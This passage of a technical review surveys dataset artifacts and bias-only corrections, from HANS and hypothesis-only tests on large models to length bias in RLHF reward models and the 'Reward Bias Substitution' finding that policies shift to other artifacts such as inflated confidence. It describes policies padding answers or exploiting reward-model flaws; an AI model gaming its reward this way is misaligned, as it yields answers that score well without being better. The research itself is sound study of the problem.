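where σ is the sigmoid function. The first term fades as the model comes to prefer the good reasoning. The second keeps pushing until Δ reaches 1, at which point an average token of the bad reasoning would be about 22,000 times less probable than one of the good reasoning. In practice the pressure probably never stops.

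### Large models on HANS

The table lists HANS accuracy for small fine-tuned models from *UNMASK* and for larger models from Feng and colleagues. R1-Distill-Qwen is a family of models trained to imitate the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1. The two papers use different prompts and test procedures, so only rows from the same paper are comparable.

| Model | Training or use | HANS |
|---|---|---|
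| BERT | ordinary training on MNLI | 52.4% |
| BERT | product | 63.8% |
| RoBERTa | ordinary training on MNLI | 74.5% |
| RoBERTa | product | 78.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | prompted | 57.1% |
| GPT-4 | prompted | 65.1% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | C2PO | 95.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | C2PO | 99.6% |

RoBERTa was pretrained more thoroughly than BERT, and with ordinary training it beats BERT trained with a product of experts. The product of experts raises BERT's score by 11.4 points and RoBERTa's by 3.5.

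The scores of 95.9% and 99.6% are not evidence that the method works in general, because HANS is one of the sources of the 15,388 training examples. Feng and colleagues kept the test pairs separate, but even BERT had reached nearly 100% after training on similar pairs. Two other ways of training on preferred and rejected answers also reached 97.7% and 99.0% with the 14B model, so most of the gain probably comes from the data. The loss in ordinary accuracy is unclear, because the paper gives the 14B model's accuracy on MNLI as 98.1% in one table and 65.9% in another.

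The low scores of prompted models are hard to interpret too. A prompted model may tend to give the same answer word whatever the input, which lowers its accuracy even if it ignores word overlap. Separate results for entailment and non-entailment pairs would help distinguish this tendency from reliance on word overlap, but Feng and colleagues report only totals. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the 7B model from early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

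Fine-tuning on ordinary data can still produce models that fail on HANS. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports fine-tuned models that answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS pairs. Half of the pairs are entailments, so the models' accuracy was at most 55.3%.

### Large models without the premise

More recent evidence comes from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, who tested eight large language models in November 2026. They removed parts of the input, such as all nouns or the whole premise, and measured how much of each model's accuracy above chance remained:

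R = 100 × (accuracy after removal − chance) / (accuracy before − chance)

Where they could, they also corrected for any preference a model had for one answer word, by subtracting each answer's average score. Before this correction, when the nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer on 87% of MNLI pairs and kept 22% of its accuracy above chance. After the correction, it kept 49%.

With the premise removed, six models kept between 17% and 39% on MNLI. For the two OLMo 3 models, this works out at about 51% accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter version and 56% for the 32-billion-parameter version. Although the OLMo models were only prompted, they guessed the label from the hypothesis about as well as a simple classifier trained on MNLI hypotheses, which got 54.3%.

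The hypothesis-only test no longer isolates artifacts for large models, because they can also answer from facts learned in training. Without the premise, GPT-4o kept 37% of its above-chance performance on ANLI, compared with 26% on MNLI. Yet annotators wrote ANLI's hypotheses to fool strong models, and the simple classifier gets only 42 to 43% accuracy there. Many ANLI premises come from Wikipedia, so GPT-4o may have already learned the relevant facts. BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes/no questions, is a clearer case. A simple classifier that saw only the questions did no better than the majority baseline, but large models without the evidence kept 64 to 89% of their above-chance performance.

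To rule out memorized test data, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built new pairs from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, following either MNLI's instructions or instructions to avoid known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers checked the labels. The table shows the range across models.

| Measure | MNLI style | Without cues |
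|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on complete pairs | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| R with nouns removed | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| R with only nouns and verbs left | 42–59 | 62–74 |

With nouns removed, all eight models kept more accuracy on hypotheses that had MNLI's cues than on hypotheses that didn't. The reverse was true in all seven models tested when only nouns and verbs were kept, which also removed words such as "not" and "never". So current models can use these old cues, and do so when the rest of the input is damaged. They don't depend on the cues, because they answer at least 93% of the complete pairs correctly without them.

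The new pairs are an easier test than HANS, though, because they lack a cue, while HANS pairs contain one that points to the wrong label. The volunteers' check also removed pairs with disputed labels, which probably made the set easier. The new pairs do not test whether a strong cue can still override the content in these models.

### What scale has changed

Increasing model size alone does not seem to stop models from relying on the artifacts. The two OLMo models were trained on the same data, and with nouns removed, they kept nearly the same share of their accuracy on MNLI, 68% for the smaller and 70% for the larger. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, was the only model that kept about the same share of its accuracy on ANLI as on MNLI. This is only weak evidence that reasoning helps, because it comes from one model tested on 400 pairs per task.

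Stronger pretraining reduces reliance on some artifacts but not others. *UNMASK* used GPT-4o to edit suspected patterns out of MNLI pairs without changing the correct label, then measured whether a classifier's prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa did not rely on three patterns that combine negations or words like "always" with other cues, but it still relied on plain word overlap and negation in the hypothesis.

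RoBERTa did worse than BERT at classifying comments as toxic or not. The artifact in this dataset is the mention of a group, such as a religion, which makes the label "toxic" more likely. With ordinary training, the lowest accuracy for any combination of group and label was 59.0% for BERT and 55.7% for RoBERTa. The product raised these figures to 66.0% and 64.9%. Retraining only the last layer on balanced groups of examples did better, reaching about 72% for both models, but it brought no gain over ordinary training on MNLI.

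Other artifacts are too broad to capture with a list of words. *CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a LLaMA-2 classifier that learned from restaurant reviews to treat the topic of food as a sign of a positive opinion. A bias-only model for this artifact would need each review's topic as its input, so someone would first have to suspect that the classifier relied on topic. Word overlap also remains a concern. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B, even when prompted to reason step by step, tended to be less accurate on inference pairs with less overlap. Those pairs were also often longer, so overlap may not be the cause.

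Large models have also made it cheaper to fix the data, which used to require people to write counterexamples. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used language models to write new pairs. MNLI's hypothesis-only classifier scored 65.5% on these pairs when the models followed MNLI's instructions and 41.9% when they had to avoid the known cues, which is still above the 33% expected from guessing. Like a bias-only model, such instructions work only for cues that someone has already noticed.

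## 2023 to 2026: bias-only models in training from preferences and rewards

Developers want a chatbot to give answers that people prefer, but they cannot ask people about every answer during training. They usually train a reward model to predict these preferences. This is a language model whose output layer gives each answer a single score. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labeled with the one that someone preferred. The chatbot's own model, called the policy, then learns by reinforcement learning to write answers that score highly.

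The best-known artifact in preference data is length. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset, where people had preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. An ordinary reward model was right 70.1% of the time, only about four percentage points more often than if it had always chosen the longer answer.

A longer answer may contain more useful detail, so length is not purely an artifact. But padding also makes an answer longer without improving it, and a policy can easily learn to pad. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards answers the reward model overrates, so an artifact can do more damage in a reward model than in a classifier.

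### Adding a bias-only reward

Most reward models turn scores into probabilities with the Bradley–Terry model. If the two answers to prompt x are y₁ and y₂, the probability that someone prefers y₁ is

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a))

This is a classification task with two labels, so the 2019 method carries over directly. Let Δr be the main model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the rejected one, and let Δb be the same difference for a bias-only model that sees only the lengths. The two models give the preferred answer odds of exp(Δr) and exp(Δb). Multiplying their probabilities and rescaling multiplies these odds, so the product of experts is σ(Δr + Δb), and the loss is

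L = −log σ(Δr + Δb)

Training updates only the main model, and the policy later learns from r alone. The original derivation left out the class prior, but this makes no difference here because the order of the two answers is arbitrary and each label is equally common.

Suppose one answer is much longer than the other, and the longer answer wins 80% of such pairs. An accurate bias-only model has a Δb of 1.39 when the longer answer won and −1.39 when the shorter one did. At the start of training, Δr is zero. A negative gradient means that training increases Δr.

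| Preferred answer | Loss, ordinary | Loss, product | Gradient on Δr, ordinary | Gradient on Δr, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.69 | 0.22 | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| Shorter | 0.69 | 1.61 | −0.50 | −0.80 |

Over 100 such pairs, ordinary training pushes towards longer answers by 80 × 0.50 = 40 and towards shorter ones by 10. With the product, both totals are 16, so the main model has nothing to learn from length alone.

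### A small, noisy expert

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, used a product of experts to counter length bias. Their bias-only model was a 560-million-parameter language model that read the whole answer instead of receiving its length as input, with random noise added to the word vectors to disrupt the meaning. It had a higher learning rate than the 7-billion-parameter main model. The design relies on the assumption that a small model with damaged input will learn something as simple as length.

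They trained both models on one joint loss. Δr and Δb are interchangeable in the sum, so only the models' differences in size, noise and learning rate determine which one learns about length. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had also trained both models together, but gave the bias-only model its own loss. The formula that Shen and colleagues print differs from the one above in that it normalizes the combined scores with a softmax before taking their difference. Read literally, this would keep the loss from falling below 0.31.

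On prompts from a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model increased the Alpaca policy's average answer length from 513 to 689. With the product, the length rose only to 586. Two other policies had much smaller increases, and the product again prevented about half of each.

The product-trained Alpaca had a win rate of 57.5% against the one trained with the ordinary reward model when humans judged, and 59.6% with GPT-4 as the judge. The human figure counts ties as half a win. However, a separate reward model based on GPT-J scored answers from the product-trained policies slightly lower in all six comparisons, which covered three policies and two sets of prompts. Those scores are hard to interpret because that reward model may give higher scores to longer answers.

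The main model still depended on length. For Alpaca, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.18 to 0.15, and the largest drop for any model was from 0.39 to 0.30. The bias-only model may also have learned more than length. When Shen and colleagues increased the experts' size from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, the bias-only expert's accuracy rose from 56.4% to 66.7%, always within one percentage point of the main expert's. Choosing the longer answer is right about 58% of the time on test data from the same source. The smallest bias-only expert could therefore be using length alone, but the larger ones must have learned part of the task, as other bias-only models that read the whole input have done.

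### Removing the correlation with length

The reward model in *ODIN* has two output layers, or heads, on the same network. One gives a quality score and the other a length score. The main loss adds the two scores inside the logistic function, as in the product of experts. The length head is not used after training.

The difference from the 2019 method lies in how the two heads come to learn different things. The length head reads the same internal representation as the quality head, so its input does not limit it to the artifact. Instead, Chen and colleagues add a penalty for each answer's scores:

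|ρ(quality score, length)| − ρ(length score, length)

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation over a batch of answers. The penalty pushes the length head's correlation with length towards 1 and the quality head's towards 0. Another term keeps the weights of the two heads orthogonal.

Requiring zero correlation with length is stricter than the product. The product's derivation assumes that length and content are independent given which answer people preferred. Under that assumption, because the longer answer wins more often, it also tends to have the better content, so a reward based only on content would still correlate with length. The penalty removes this legitimate correlation too.

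Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, returned to a bias-only model that sees nothing but length. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, which picks up the artifact.
2. Train a small network to predict that model's scores from the answer's length alone.
3. Continue training the reward model on the preference data, with a penalty on the correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. Every eight steps, switch between training the reward model and refitting the small network.

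The bias-only model here predicts the main model's scores, whereas in the 2019 method it predicts the labels. It can therefore track changes in how much the main model relies on length. It can also fit a curved relationship between length and reward. For answers under 100 tokens, the reward rose almost in proportion to length, but for longer answers it leveled off or fell slightly. A penalty proportional to length would therefore correct long answers too much or short ones too little.

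The table gives reward-model accuracy in percent. If length and content are independent in the sense above, a reward model that ignores length should be about equally accurate on both kinds of pair.

| Reward model | Training | Longer answer won | Shorter answer won | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | ordinary | 86.8 | 39.3 | 70.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | *ODIN* | 82.4 | 45.4 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ordinary | 80.7 | 56.9 | 70.1 |
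| Qwen2.5-7B | *ODIN* | 78.6 | 59.5 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FiMi-RM | 73.6 | 65.7 | 69.8 |
| Gemma2-9B | ordinary | 80.9 | 47.6 | 66.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | *ODIN* | 76.8 | 56.7 | 67.8 |
| Gemma2-9B | FiMi-RM | 69.1 | 66.4 | 67.3 |

In-distribution accuracy hardly changes, and for Gemma2-9B it improves. FiMi-RM comes closest to equal accuracy on pairs where the longer answer won and pairs where the shorter one did. With *ODIN*, a rank correlation between Vicuna-7B's scores and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, but the model still gets fewer than half of the pairs right when the shorter answer won.

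Both results can hold because the penalty uses a correlation across answers to different prompts. A reward model can lower that correlation by giving lower scores to every answer on prompts that tend to get long ones. This doesn't change how two answers to the same prompt compare, so the model can still score the longer one higher.

The policies also improved. With GPT-4 as the judge, policies trained with *ODIN* scored higher than ordinary policies of the same average length. Matching the lengths controls for the judge's preference for long answers. In the FiMi-RM experiments, the reward models labeled pairs of answers, and the policy learned directly from those labels. For Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM's labels reduced the average answer length from 254 to 174 tokens and raised the length-corrected win rate from 58.6% to 62.2%.

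None of these three papers tests the most direct version of the 2019 method, in which a frozen bias-only model takes only length as input and enters the loss as Δb. It is therefore unclear whether the correlation penalties improve on that version.

### When one artifact replaces another

If a policy can no longer raise its reward by writing more, it may learn to exploit another artifact. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Bias Substitution* with a simple length penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with four runs each at λ = 0, 4 and 8.

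| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (1 = perfectly, 0.5 = not at all) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, nor did the rate at which the model gave in to users who disagreed with it. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes in both. Lamparth and colleagues explain that hedging takes words and that reward models tend to favor confident answers.

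But the experiment does not establish this mechanism. Shorter answers might lower accuracy directly, without any move to a different artifact. The penalty was also fixed rather than based on an estimate of how much the reward model overvalued length, so it may have been too large. A bias-only model fitted to the data would at least provide an estimate of the size of the correction.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that testing a reward model on a fixed dataset cannot rule out such side effects. In their example, the reward adds up length, a second artifact and true quality. A policy trained on this reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its starting point, shifts each feature according to its covariance with the reward. Removing length from the reward therefore changes the average of any feature f by

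−Cov(length, f) / β

where the covariance is taken over the starting policy's answers. If its longer answers tend to be better, removing length lowers quality. If they tend to be worse, quality rises. The reward model, the correction and the test data are the same in both cases, so no score computed from them can distinguish the two. The same formula says that confidence rises if the starting policy's shorter answers are the more confident ones, which would fit the experiment.

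However, they define substitution broadly, as any change in another artifact without an improvement in quality. In the proof's example of harmful substitution, the second artifact actually decreases along with quality.

They re-tested two published corrections on five reward models, using each model to pick the best of several answers. One correction estimates the average reward at each length by local regression and subtracts it. Across all AlpacaEval prompts, this reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now favored shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before the correction. On math problems, all five favored longer answers. The length-corrected win rate fell for two reward models and rose for two others.

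This is direct evidence that a correlation across prompts can hide what happens within each prompt, the weakness that the *ODIN* accuracies suggest. None of the experiments used a product of experts, but nothing in the formula suggests that it would avoid the problem. The bias-only model learns from the preference data, but the side effects depend on correlations in the policy's own answers.

Classifiers can show a similar effect. When Zhao, Wang and colleagues trained BERT against negation alone, it got worse on HANS. One can add a bias-only reward for each known artifact to the sum inside the logistic function, much as Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues combined two bias-only models for MNLI. This does not correct for artifacts nobody has listed, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward to train a model or select answers, then measuring at least length, confidence and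 sycophancy in the results. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to rule out substitution.

### Editing a finished reward model

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) target five artifacts at once without further training: length, paragraph breaks, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. For each artifact, they find the neurons whose activity correlates with it most strongly over 500 examples. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, they replace the activity of these neurons, less than 2% of the total, with its median value, so that it no longer varies between answers.

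The method avoids a trade-off mainly by changing very little. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for FsfairX, a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

| Correction | Better answer is longer | Better answer is shorter | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.14 | 77.93 | 86.68 |
| Length penalty | 93.45 | 85.12 | 89.67 |
| Local regression | 93.45 | 85.95 | 90.08 |
| Neuron editing | 95.25 | 78.02 | 86.80 |

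The simpler corrections lose less than 2 points when the better answer is longer and gain 7 to 8 when it is shorter. Neuron editing gains about 0.1 points in both cases. It looks better when the reward models are used to label data for training a policy. For Llama-3-8B, neuron editing raised the length-corrected win rate from 37.8% to 39.5% with FsfairX and from 37.5% to 41.9% with GRM, a smaller reward model. It also raised the uncorrected win rate with both. The length penalty gave a higher length-corrected win rate, about 44%, but lowered the uncorrected one.

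The same experiments may show a case of substitution. When the policy was Gemma2 and GRM labeled its training data, the length penalty made answers shorter but raised the average number of exclamation marks per answer from 0.50 to 0.66. Local regression raised it to 0.62, while with neuron editing it was 0.49. When FsfairX labeled the data, neither length correction raised the average. These averages have no error bars, so they are weaker evidence than the repeated runs of Lamparth and colleagues, but they suggest that correcting for several artifacts can avoid a side effect of correcting for length alone.

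### A deliberately biased policy

Reinforcement learning can also teach an artifact when the reward comes from a fixed rule, such as whether an answer is correct. *Beyond Perceptual Shortcuts* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this using CLEVRER, a dataset of questions about videos of colliding objects. A typical question is what would happen if the cylinder were removed. In 74% of the training questions, removing the object doesn't change the answer, so a model can ignore the condition and report what happens in the video.

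After ordinary reinforcement learning on 1,000 questions, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 63.1% on the answer options that require reasoning about the removal.

To counteract this, Wu and colleagues first trained a biased policy. They selected questions that the shortcut solves and deleted the condition, leaving only "Which event will happen?" Reinforcement learning on 500 such questions produced a policy that describes the video and does not reason about changes to it. They then froze this policy and trained the main policy to maximize

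reward + β · KL(main policy ‖ biased policy)

The KL divergence measures how much the two policies' probabilities differ. Reinforcement learning normally subtracts such a term to keep a policy close to its starting point. Adding the term instead pushes the main policy away from the biased one, which is not used after training.

| Training | CLEVRER | MMVU (other video questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 64.9% | 52.0% |
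| Pushed away from the biased policy | 79.1% | 56.8% |
| Pulled towards the biased policy | 74.3% | 52.6% |
| Pushed away from an unrelated video model | 75.4% | 53.1% |

The full method gains 14.2 points on CLEVRER, but pulling the main policy towards the biased one also gains 9.4, so most of the improvement there must come from something other than avoiding the shortcut. The MMVU results support the method better, because pushing the main policy away from the biased one is the only variant that gains more than about a point. The main results don't separate questions that require reasoning from those the shortcut solves, so they don't show whether the model regained its lost reasoning ability.

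This is a rare example of training a text-generating model against a biased one, and it avoids the sum over all possible answers that a product of experts would need. But the KL term is cruder than a product, which has no effect where the bias-only model is uncertain. The KL term rewards any difference from the biased policy, including unusual wording. If the main policy is nearly certain of a token that has a one-in-a-million probability under the biased policy, the term adds about 0.14 at β = 0.01 and 1.4 at β = 0.1. The larger value is as big as a typical difference in reward after the training algorithm rescales rewards. At β = 0.1, accuracy on CLEVRER fell to 62.2%, lower than with ordinary training. Wu and colleagues attribute this drop to the main policy unlearning useful knowledge along with the shortcut.
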